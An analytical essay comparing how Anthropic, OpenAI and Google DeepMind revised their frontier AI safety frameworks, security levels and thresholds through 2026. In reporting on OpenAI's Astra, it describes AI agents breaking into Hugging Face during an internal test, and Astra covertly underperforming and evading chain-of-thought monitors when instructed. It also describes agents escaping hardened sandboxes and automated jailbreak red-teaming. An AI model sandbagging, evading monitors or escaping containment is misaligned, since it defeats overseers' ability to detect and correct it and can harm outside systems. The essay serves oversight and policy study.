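Anthropic concedes much of this. It wrote that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz is mostly right about releases. Apart from some promises that depend on what competitors do, nothing in the table requires Anthropic to withhold a model until its security reaches a named level. He is less right if he means that the whole policy is empty, because the promise to keep the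 ASL-3 protections is specific enough that Anthropic could break it.

### Insiders with full access

Anthropic now only recommends protection against the most privileged insiders, and only at the threshold for automated research. It calls for a strong argument that even malicious employees with "maximal levels of access" will not gain a significant ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. They should also account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and for the chance that someone secretly modifies a model.

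| Text | Theft by states | Insiders with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, sketch of ASL-4 (2023) | Prohibitively costly | Still prohibitively costly with many employees helping |
| Version 2.1 (March 2025) | ASL-4 security would protect against it | Better protection as part of preparing for ASL-4 |
| Version 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | Better protection as part of "higher security levels" |
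| Version 3.4 (July 2026), recommendations | Security near RAND SL4 | Controls on everyone, up to the chief executive |
| Version 3.4 (July 2026), own plan | Research projects on extreme security | Central logs that AI searches for concerning behaviour |

The recommendation is much broader than the old footnotes. It would cover every engineer Anthropic put out of scope in May 2025, and it addresses misuse of the model inside the company as well as theft. But it applies only once AI can do the work of whole research teams or dramatically speeds up progress. The SL4 recommendation for new types of weapon would add some protection against insiders earlier, since RAND includes insiders from SL3 upwards. Anthropic has not committed to either recommendation.

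Anthropic's plan relies more on watching insiders than on restricting them. Anthropic wants "eyes on everything", meaning that it would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. This is a reasonable way to protect against engineers who need their access to do their jobs, and it disrupts research less than having a second person inspect every command. But a record of a theft may come too late, because nobody can recall copied weights, so monitoring would work best together with Anthropic's limits on outgoing data.

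### How the thresholds moved after February 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 dealt with the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The other three revisions each changed a threshold, which changed when the plans and recommendations would apply.

The threshold for automated research caused the most difficulty. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. If a normal year multiplied "effective" computing power by nine, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9²). Anthropic also added that its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists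 and engineers at a competitive cost.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the actual rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. Suppose that progress was ninefold a year before then, that a chip shortage would cut it to threefold, and that AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because ninefold progress would otherwise take two years (3² = 9). That could have been enough under version 3.1, but it is not enough under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before.

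Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might just be continuing, while the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is a fair reason, but the change makes the threshold harder to cross, and the recommendation on privileged insiders is in the same row. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In version 3.3, published on 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new types of weapon. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The damage required is also lower, at a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Two weeks later, in *System Card: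 Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, although it found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model that gives significant help without replacing a specialist could have met that part of the old test but would not meet the new one. The new test also sets a lower bar for damage, however, so it is not clear that the revision made the threshold harder to cross overall. Crossing it would have mattered less than in May 2025. If Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's plan would have required the company to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers, but not to raise its security to SL4. Anthropic's page on its safety goals still had the old wording in October 2026.

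### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Much of Anthropic's own plan comes from that page, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates. In the policy, Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to publicly grade its progress on them. It hopes that public deadlines will get departments with other priorities to cooperate, as it believes the ASL-3 standard did. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

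By 19 October 2026, the main results were as follows:

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
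| Oversight and testing to keep models in line with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October 2026 |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
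| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, and widened in October |

Anthropic also counted its Advanced AI Framework as fulfilling a goal to write a roadmap for policymakers, and in October it set two new policy goals. It recorded no goal as missed. Readers can partly check its grading, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording and dates of goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped.

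The mock research environment is the closest thing in the Roadmap to the 2023 sketch of ASL-4. It is meant to test how research would work, and how much slower it would be, under extreme security such as networks cut off from the internet. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase to focus resources on more immediate security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes, measured the loss of productivity and listed the controls it would need. It had not done much work on the physical security in the original project, but it now planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests the work had made it more optimistic.

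Anthropic has moved more slowly on confidential computing, another part of the 2023 sketch. In February 2026, it listed a candidate project to study whether it could use the technique throughout its research, but it chose two other projects. In October 2026, more than three years after naming the technique, the company still had no separate goal for it in the Roadmap.

Anthropic's best result was in red-teaming. It built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the people in its bug bounty, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. Across the 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks to months. This is much better evidence than a company's statement that its red-teaming has improved. However, the original goal covered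 chemical weapons too. The result is also a warning, because Anthropic's 2025 case for its deployment safeguards relied partly on how many hours a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak, and an attacker with a similar automated system might need far less time.

The goal on Claude's Constitution went less well. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the document. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. In July it had already relaxed the deadline for updating the public document, which now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text rather than from the internal change. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its target date. Dropping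 a check that found nothing new may be sensible, but the reduced testing is a shortfall.

Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could be as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal, however, is not due until July 2027. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could develop such a model before meeting the July 2027 goal, unless one of its promises about competitors applied.

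### Cyber capabilities and the Mythos models

Anthropic's policy has become less specific about hacking since 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic required experts to red-team ASL-3 models for cybersecurity risks before deployment, and named cyberattacks in its sketch of ASL-4. By version 2.1, the policy had neither a threshold nor required safeguards for cyber operations. Anthropic kept them under "ongoing assessment" and said it would consider phased releases or different levels of access for different users. Version 2.2 left this unchanged, and the table in version 3.4 has no row for cyber. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models in 2026, it used a measure it had mentioned as a possibility a year earlier, but it had no written standard for who should get access, what protections they needed or when the limits could end. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic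 may take precautions the policy does not require. Because the policy does not require the Mythos limits, Anthropic can also relax them without amending it. The Roadmap's goal of automating attack investigations will initially focus on cyberattacks and cover only some of Anthropic's products. It concerns detecting misuse, not deciding who may use a model.

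## OpenAI's safeguards for the High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named a Critical level of capability without specifying the safeguards for it, a gap much like Anthropic's at ASL-4. Anthropic replaced its policy before any model needed the missing standard. OpenAI still had not worked out its safeguards in August 2026, when it found that a model called Astra might already have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had them, described the safeguards such a model requires, and announced that Astra's were good enough for release.

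### The rules of 2023 and 2025

In the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated a model's risk before and after adding safeguards. The two main rules used the rating after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it then rated medium or lower, and could go on developing it only if it rated high or lower. OpenAI also promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model that rated high or critical before safeguards, to keep anyone from taking the weights. OpenAI (2025) repeated the deployment and development rules in February 2025, two months before it replaced them.

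The two rules did not name particular safeguards. OpenAI could release a model that rated critical without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its rating to medium. To check whether they did, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it later called "flawed". A model that has learned to refuse will do badly on a test of direct requests, but its score is weak evidence of what someone with a good jailbreak could get out of it.

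The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, bases a model's level on capability alone, so safeguards cannot lower it. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

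| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | No release while the risk stays high after safeguards | Release only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and security controls during development |
| Critical | No further development while the risk stays critical after safeguards | Sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release |

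In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level in one of the three kinds of capability it tracks (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

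OpenAI's halt is a clearer consequence than Anthropic attached to its own unwritten standard. But it appears in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", and it ends when OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards. The clause sets no minimum level of detail for the specification and does not require OpenAI to show it to anyone outside the company. Elsewhere, the framework also requires the safeguards to work.

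OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the new version, objected that OpenAI had not stated any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

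Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined which actions the framework requires, encourages and merely allows, and concluded that it allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. The text supports this conclusion. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. That person may accept any remaining risk and can act without the panel. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The 2023 rules at least tied release to a score, while "sufficiently minimize" depends on the judgement of the person deciding. Still, a framework can influence a company without guaranteeing anything, and OpenAI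 cited this one when it delayed parts of its work on Astra.

### What OpenAI wrote down for High

An appendix to the framework groups safeguards for the High level by the source of the danger. For malicious users, OpenAI could argue that they cannot get the dangerous help (robustness), that OpenAI will catch them before they do too much harm (monitoring), or that it gives access only to people it trusts. For a model that causes harm on its own initiative, OpenAI could argue that the model lacks the ability, has sound values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or has no access to the tools it would need. One of these arguments may be enough, provided it covers every plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI describes the safeguards listed under each argument as illustrative rather than a checklist.

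The security section is firmer. OpenAI "will require" a list of practices for High models, including limited access to the weights with strong authentication, staff on call around the clock, and regular checks by outside auditors. But OpenAI does not specify which attackers these practices must stop beyond "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from interns to foreign intelligence services. Because it has not promised to stop any particular group of insiders, it will not need a footnote like Anthropic's of May 2025. An auditor could check whether the practices exist but would have no specified attacker to assess them against.

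### High safeguards in biology

OpenAI first applied the High safeguards for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. It did so as a precaution, as it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined its preparations in June, which included stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls.

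The most important safeguard besides refusal training was a two-stage monitor, which OpenAI still used a year later. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then classified each answer using a list of threats, and blocked the answer if the risk was too high.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company judges such measures. OpenAI thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". Anthropic had interpreted its own standard in almost the same way, as a duty to create "significant obstacles" for attackers. Neither company stated this interpretation when it first wrote its standard. Both interpretations are inadequate if an attacker can get what they need in one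 successful session.

In outside tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of a set of requests that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, thought a model should refuse. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2 percent. Astra allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. SecureBio had noted that the answers that get through vary a good deal in risk, so not all of them were dangerous. But OpenAI has never published a pass mark, so if 82.9 percent is sufficient for High, it is hard to say why 66.2 percent was sufficient a few months earlier.

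### High safeguards in cybersecurity, and the gap inside the company

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Cyber misuse is harder to police than biological misuse because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. A company that wants to know whether a flaw in its software matters will often try to exploit it. OpenAI therefore combined refusals and monitoring with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers a more permissive version of the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, for instance, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its words.

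These protections were for customers. For a model with High cyber capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's wishes), but only for "large-scale internal deployment". A test in a research cluster is not a release and may not count as a large-scale deployment. In July 2026, during such a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

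OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. This shows that OpenAI misjudged when safeguards should begin, though it does not prove a breach of the framework, because the High standard is so loosely written. OpenAI wrote the standard as if danger begins when many people use a model, but a model that can attack computers may be dangerous as soon as somebody tests it.

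### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI was still repairing this gap when it began to suspect that Astra was Critical.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and pauses work on the model that does not yet meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold, and promises to revise the framework |
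| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model and sets out the safeguards required |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with its strongest cyber functions restricted, and publishes the system card |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

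OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a version lacking some of the normal protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was still only High, so its choice of the stricter label counts in its favour.

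The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI made it after the Hugging Face break-in to secure the systems in which its models train, so it was not the halt that the framework requires. Because of Astra's capabilities, OpenAI separately announced requirements on 7 August and paused work that fell short of them. The largest run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI set higher standards for it.

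### Whether the framework required a full halt

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training of Astra in August under the new controls. On 18 August, it said that some Astra training and tests already met those controls, while "a significant number" of other jobs remained paused. Whether continuing this work complied with the framework depends on when the halt clause took effect.

On the reading most favorable to OpenAI, the clause applies once the company has determined that a model is Critical. OpenAI announced that determination for Astra on 1 September and described the required safeguards in the same post, so no model was officially Critical while its safeguards were unspecified. Until then, Astra was a model "forecasted to reach" Critical. The framework requires additional safeguards for such a model during development but does not mention a halt.

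On a stricter reading, the clause applies as soon as a model has the capability, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. Astra presumably did not become much better at hacking between 7 August and 1 September, while OpenAI gathered more evidence of its ability. If the clause already applied on 7 August, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. Its best defence would be that the security requirements it announced that day specified those safeguards. That defence is reasonable but not very strong, because a list of headings such as "restricted network and tool access" falls short of a standard.

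The stricter reading fits the clause's purpose better. If only a formal finding can trigger the halt, a company can avoid it by delaying the finding until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's policy addressed this by requiring ASL-3 when the company could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such rule for the halt, although in practice OpenAI did act when it could not rule this out, despite the considerable burden.

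| Framework, April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused part of the work from 7 August and described the safeguards on 1 September |
| Extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical | Added isolation, monitoring and encryption in August |
| Expects to update the framework before any model is Critical | Judged Astra under the 2025 text and promised an update later |
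| Sufficient safeguards before release | Leadership judged them sufficient, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI did not do what the third row describes. It broke no promise, since it had written only "we expect", but it had sixteen months to write the missing standard. During that time, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". According to OpenAI, the risk assessments in the new document mainly cover models that it has released, so they were of little help with a danger that begins during development.

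### What the Critical standard contains

The nearest thing to a Critical standard is a short section of the 1 September post, headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". It says safeguards against malicious users must "robustly prevent" anyone from using Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI also wants the model itself to meet a "very high standard for alignment", with safeguards that can "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions as a second layer.

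These are outcomes, and OpenAI did not quantify "robustly", "very high" or "rapidly". The post of 18 August gives more exact requirements for work inside the company. Jobs that run model-written code need stronger isolation. A single breach must not be enough to give access to the internet or other internal networks. Monitoring must cover all training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

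OpenAI's safeguards are most specific about how to respond to an alarm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. A misbehaving agent might therefore continue for about an hour after detection. This is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first attack on the browser, but an agent that already has a working exploit could do a lot of harm in an hour.

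Neither part of the September section covers theft of the model weights, although the halt clause called for security controls as well as safeguards. OpenAI did encrypt the weights and restrict access to them, and it describes an insider-risk programme and controls to detect attempted theft. But it published no security standard for the Critical level that defines which attackers its protections must stop. Anthropic never wrote its ASL-4 security standard, but it had at least said that the standard would protect against states.

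According to the system card, OpenAI compiled an internal safeguards report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". This follows the procedure in the framework. OpenAI did not say who decided that the large training run could restart on 28 August, four days before it published the standard. For a model that is dangerous during development, that decision mattered as much as the decision to release it.

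### The evidence that Astra met it

OpenAI's argument that its safeguards limit misuse rests partly on refusals. On a set of known cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison slightly favors Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, and the figures exclude the monitors that would catch some of the requests the models did not refuse.

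OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours on one part of the search. It found some that got help with writing exploits, and put fixes in place. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The firms could see which layer of the defences had blocked each attempt, so their failure is better evidence that the defences work than a failure by ordinary users would be.

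Much of the remaining protection comes from restricting access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would not say when the general version would arrive. The general version came out two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and a tier for vetted defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. With ordinary access, Astra completes 2.4 percent of tasks that ask for an exploit proving a flaw is real, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind security teams run against their own systems, the figures are 7.4 and 76.9 percent. But Daybreak Blue users get full answers to only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced requests.

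So the public version is probably much less useful to attackers than the model OpenAI tested in August. Part of the risk now lies in how OpenAI vets users. It checks individuals' identities and requires them to use extra account security. A stolen Daybreak Blue account would be valuable to attackers, and OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considers.

The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is less settled. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The model faces very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, where OpenAI planted decoys. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

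These are big improvements if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. In the simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test 8.83 percent of the time, compared with 2.56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

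OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that monitoring, the second layer, is harder for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts), and Astra has more control over what it writes there. In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's.

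In another experiment, a monitor that also saw the model's actions did much better, catching every attack Astra made on the decoys when instructed to. Crude misbehaviour shows up in a model's actions, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra hid its abilities only when OpenAI told it to. But the framework uses test scores to decide which level a model has reached, so a later model that hid its abilities unprompted might never trigger the safeguards it needed.

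For High models, the framework's appendix suggests testing oversight by having red-teamers train or play a hostile agent, which the monitors must catch at a high rate. Astra would probably not pass cleanly, since it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when told to commit sabotage. This does not put OpenAI in breach, because the appendix is illustrative and lets a company rely on good alignment instead of oversight, as OpenAI mainly does. But OpenAI's September standard also calls for rapid detection and containment, and the monitor on its public products has limits. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and for some requests from software developers it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

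Most of this evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, and shows convincingly that Astra's safeguards are better. To show that they are good enough for a Critical model, OpenAI would have needed to say beforehand what standard they had to meet.

### The promised revision and the proposal for safety cases

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised a revised version that would combine its safeguards for training and deployment. In late September it paused its most capable models again, this time stopping both training and testing.

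OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, is the best indication of where the revision is heading. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

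The proposal would change the if-then design considerably. Under the framework, a developer first has to decide that a model is High or Critical, and the argument over August shows how much can depend on when it does so. The proposal would require developers to justify their safeguards for every frontier run, whatever the tests had found. This duty would also cover the work inside the company that the High standard left exposed. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. It said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Until that exists, OpenAI can continue a run with a weak safety case, or none, without breaking a written rule.

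In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, OpenAI reports that it now trains and tests frontier models in offline environments, and that it used its strongest models to attack the barriers. The attacking agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These results are a good reason to distrust any safeguard, including the isolation OpenAI required in August, until someone has tried hard to break it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges the safeguards by stage, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release.

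OpenAI has not yet written the Critical standard for biology either, so the halt clause still matters there. OpenAI found that Astra had not reached that level, but it has begun preparing by working on four attack scenarios, holding a two-day workshop with 25 specialists, and drawing up a longer list of possible safeguards. Judging by what it has published, OpenAI started preparing earlier in biology than it did in cybersecurity.

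OpenAI has since proposed that developers across the industry agree on successive thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

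## Google DeepMind's use of RAND security levels

OpenAI listed security practices for its High models without specifying which attackers they must stop. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, specifies this using RAND's levels SL1 to SL5, which rank security by the strongest attacker it can stop. Since February 2025, the company's Frontier Safety Framework has assigned a RAND level to most of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind cannot rewrite RAND's definitions, but it has changed which level goes with which threshold and how binding that level is.

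### Which level went with which threshold

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, used five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. Level 1, which Google DeepMind equated roughly with RAND's level 3, limited access to the most valuable weights. Level 4, which it equated with RAND's level 5, generally gave people no access to the weights. Google DeepMind did not assign any of these levels to a threshold, but planned to do so once it understood the risks better.

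*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that these levels were mostly about developers' access to the weights and neglected other parts of security, but it credited the company with showing how they corresponded to RAND's. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind replaced its own scale with RAND's. It changed the assignments again in versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026).

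| Threshold | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons (from 2.0, also chemical, radiological and nuclear) | No level assigned | SL2 (new) | SL2 | SL2+ (raised) |
| Automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | No level assigned | SL2 (new) | Threshold dropped | None |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | No level assigned | SL2 (new) | SL2 | SL2+ (raised) |
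| Manipulating people on a large scale | No threshold | No threshold | SL2 (new) | SL2+ (raised) |
| Speeding up AI research | No level assigned | SL3 (new) | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automating AI research | No level assigned | SL4, for the whole field (new) | The same | The same |
| Acquiring resources and running copies of itself | No level assigned | Threshold dropped | None | None |
| Undermining human control | No threshold | Threshold added, no level | No level | Lower-tier threshold, "adequate" security |

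In version 3.1 the company also added a lower threshold for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe" harm, without recommending a particular security level for it.

SL2 was a low security level for models that could help with weapons, because it does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which applies at a similar threshold, covers criminal gangs and corporate spies. Google DeepMind argued in version 2.0 that such a model would most help people with few resources, who were unlikely to be able to steal it. Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's argument about insiders also applies here, because the person who steals the model may not be the one who finally uses it.

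For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind acknowledged in version 3.0 that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommended a security level that would not stop them, arguing that automated defences might also improve and that stronger security would slow innovation.

Google DeepMind changed its capability thresholds more than its security levels. In 2024, it had a separate threshold for helping experts develop new biological weapons, a capability for which a developer might want security above SL2. Version 2.0 kept only a threshold for helping people with few resources, which version 3.0 extended to those with "low to medium" resources.

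Google DeepMind's threshold for faster AI research originally gave the example of a model that could make algorithms improve three times as fast. In version 2.0, the example was doubling the overall rate of progress, and the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to do this. Version 3.0 removed the number and the word "can", so a model now reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially. This criterion is easier to measure, but it is a poor trigger for protection against theft. A thief can use a model for AI research whether or not its developer has done so, and by the time the developer has seen the acceleration, the weights will have existed for some time.

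### Security Level 2+

Google DeepMind defines SL2+, which is not on RAND's scale, as SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These measures "may include" a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for employees with sensitive access, red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers, and staff who respond to incidents around the clock.

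The direction of the change is welcome. Google DeepMind extended its standard to cover insiders, whereas Anthropic had excluded all insiders with access to the weights from its own standard eleven months earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, describes the change as especially valuable now that people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

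However, it is hard to tell how much protection the plus sign adds. The company gives background checks as an example of the additional measures, but a page later it counts them among the "baseline controls" that already deal effectively with insider misuse. It also left its reasoning on weapons almost unchanged, still arguing that the likely users are not a serious theft threat at the level of OC3, RAND's name for the class of attackers that SL3 should stop. That argument supported choosing SL2, but it does not explain why Google DeepMind now wants some protection against OC3 attackers, or why the company did not choose SL3.

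### Recommendations, and what they require of others

The security levels are recommendations. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind presented them as the minimum the whole field should apply, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it removed that condition but still wrote that the recommended levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". It is most emphatic about SL4 for fully automated AI research, which it says the field must take on "as a whole". Anthropic later also treated security near SL4 as a recommendation for the industry.

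This argument makes sense if several developers have equally capable models. A thief who cannot steal Google's weights can steal a rival's, so Google would pay for better security and the world would be little safer. But the argument is weak when one developer is ahead, because there is no equivalent model to steal elsewhere. A company that leads even for a few months has good reason to protect its weights during that time, whether or not its rivals protect theirs.

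Version 3.0 also introduced criteria for deciding whether a model that has reached a threshold poses an acceptable risk. Google DeepMind can apply the recommended security level, or it can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It says the second option might apply, for instance, if its security matches what others apply to similar models or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Version 3.0 presented the criteria only as examples of what would make a risk acceptable. Version 3.1 made them firmer by deleting the words "for example", but kept the second option.

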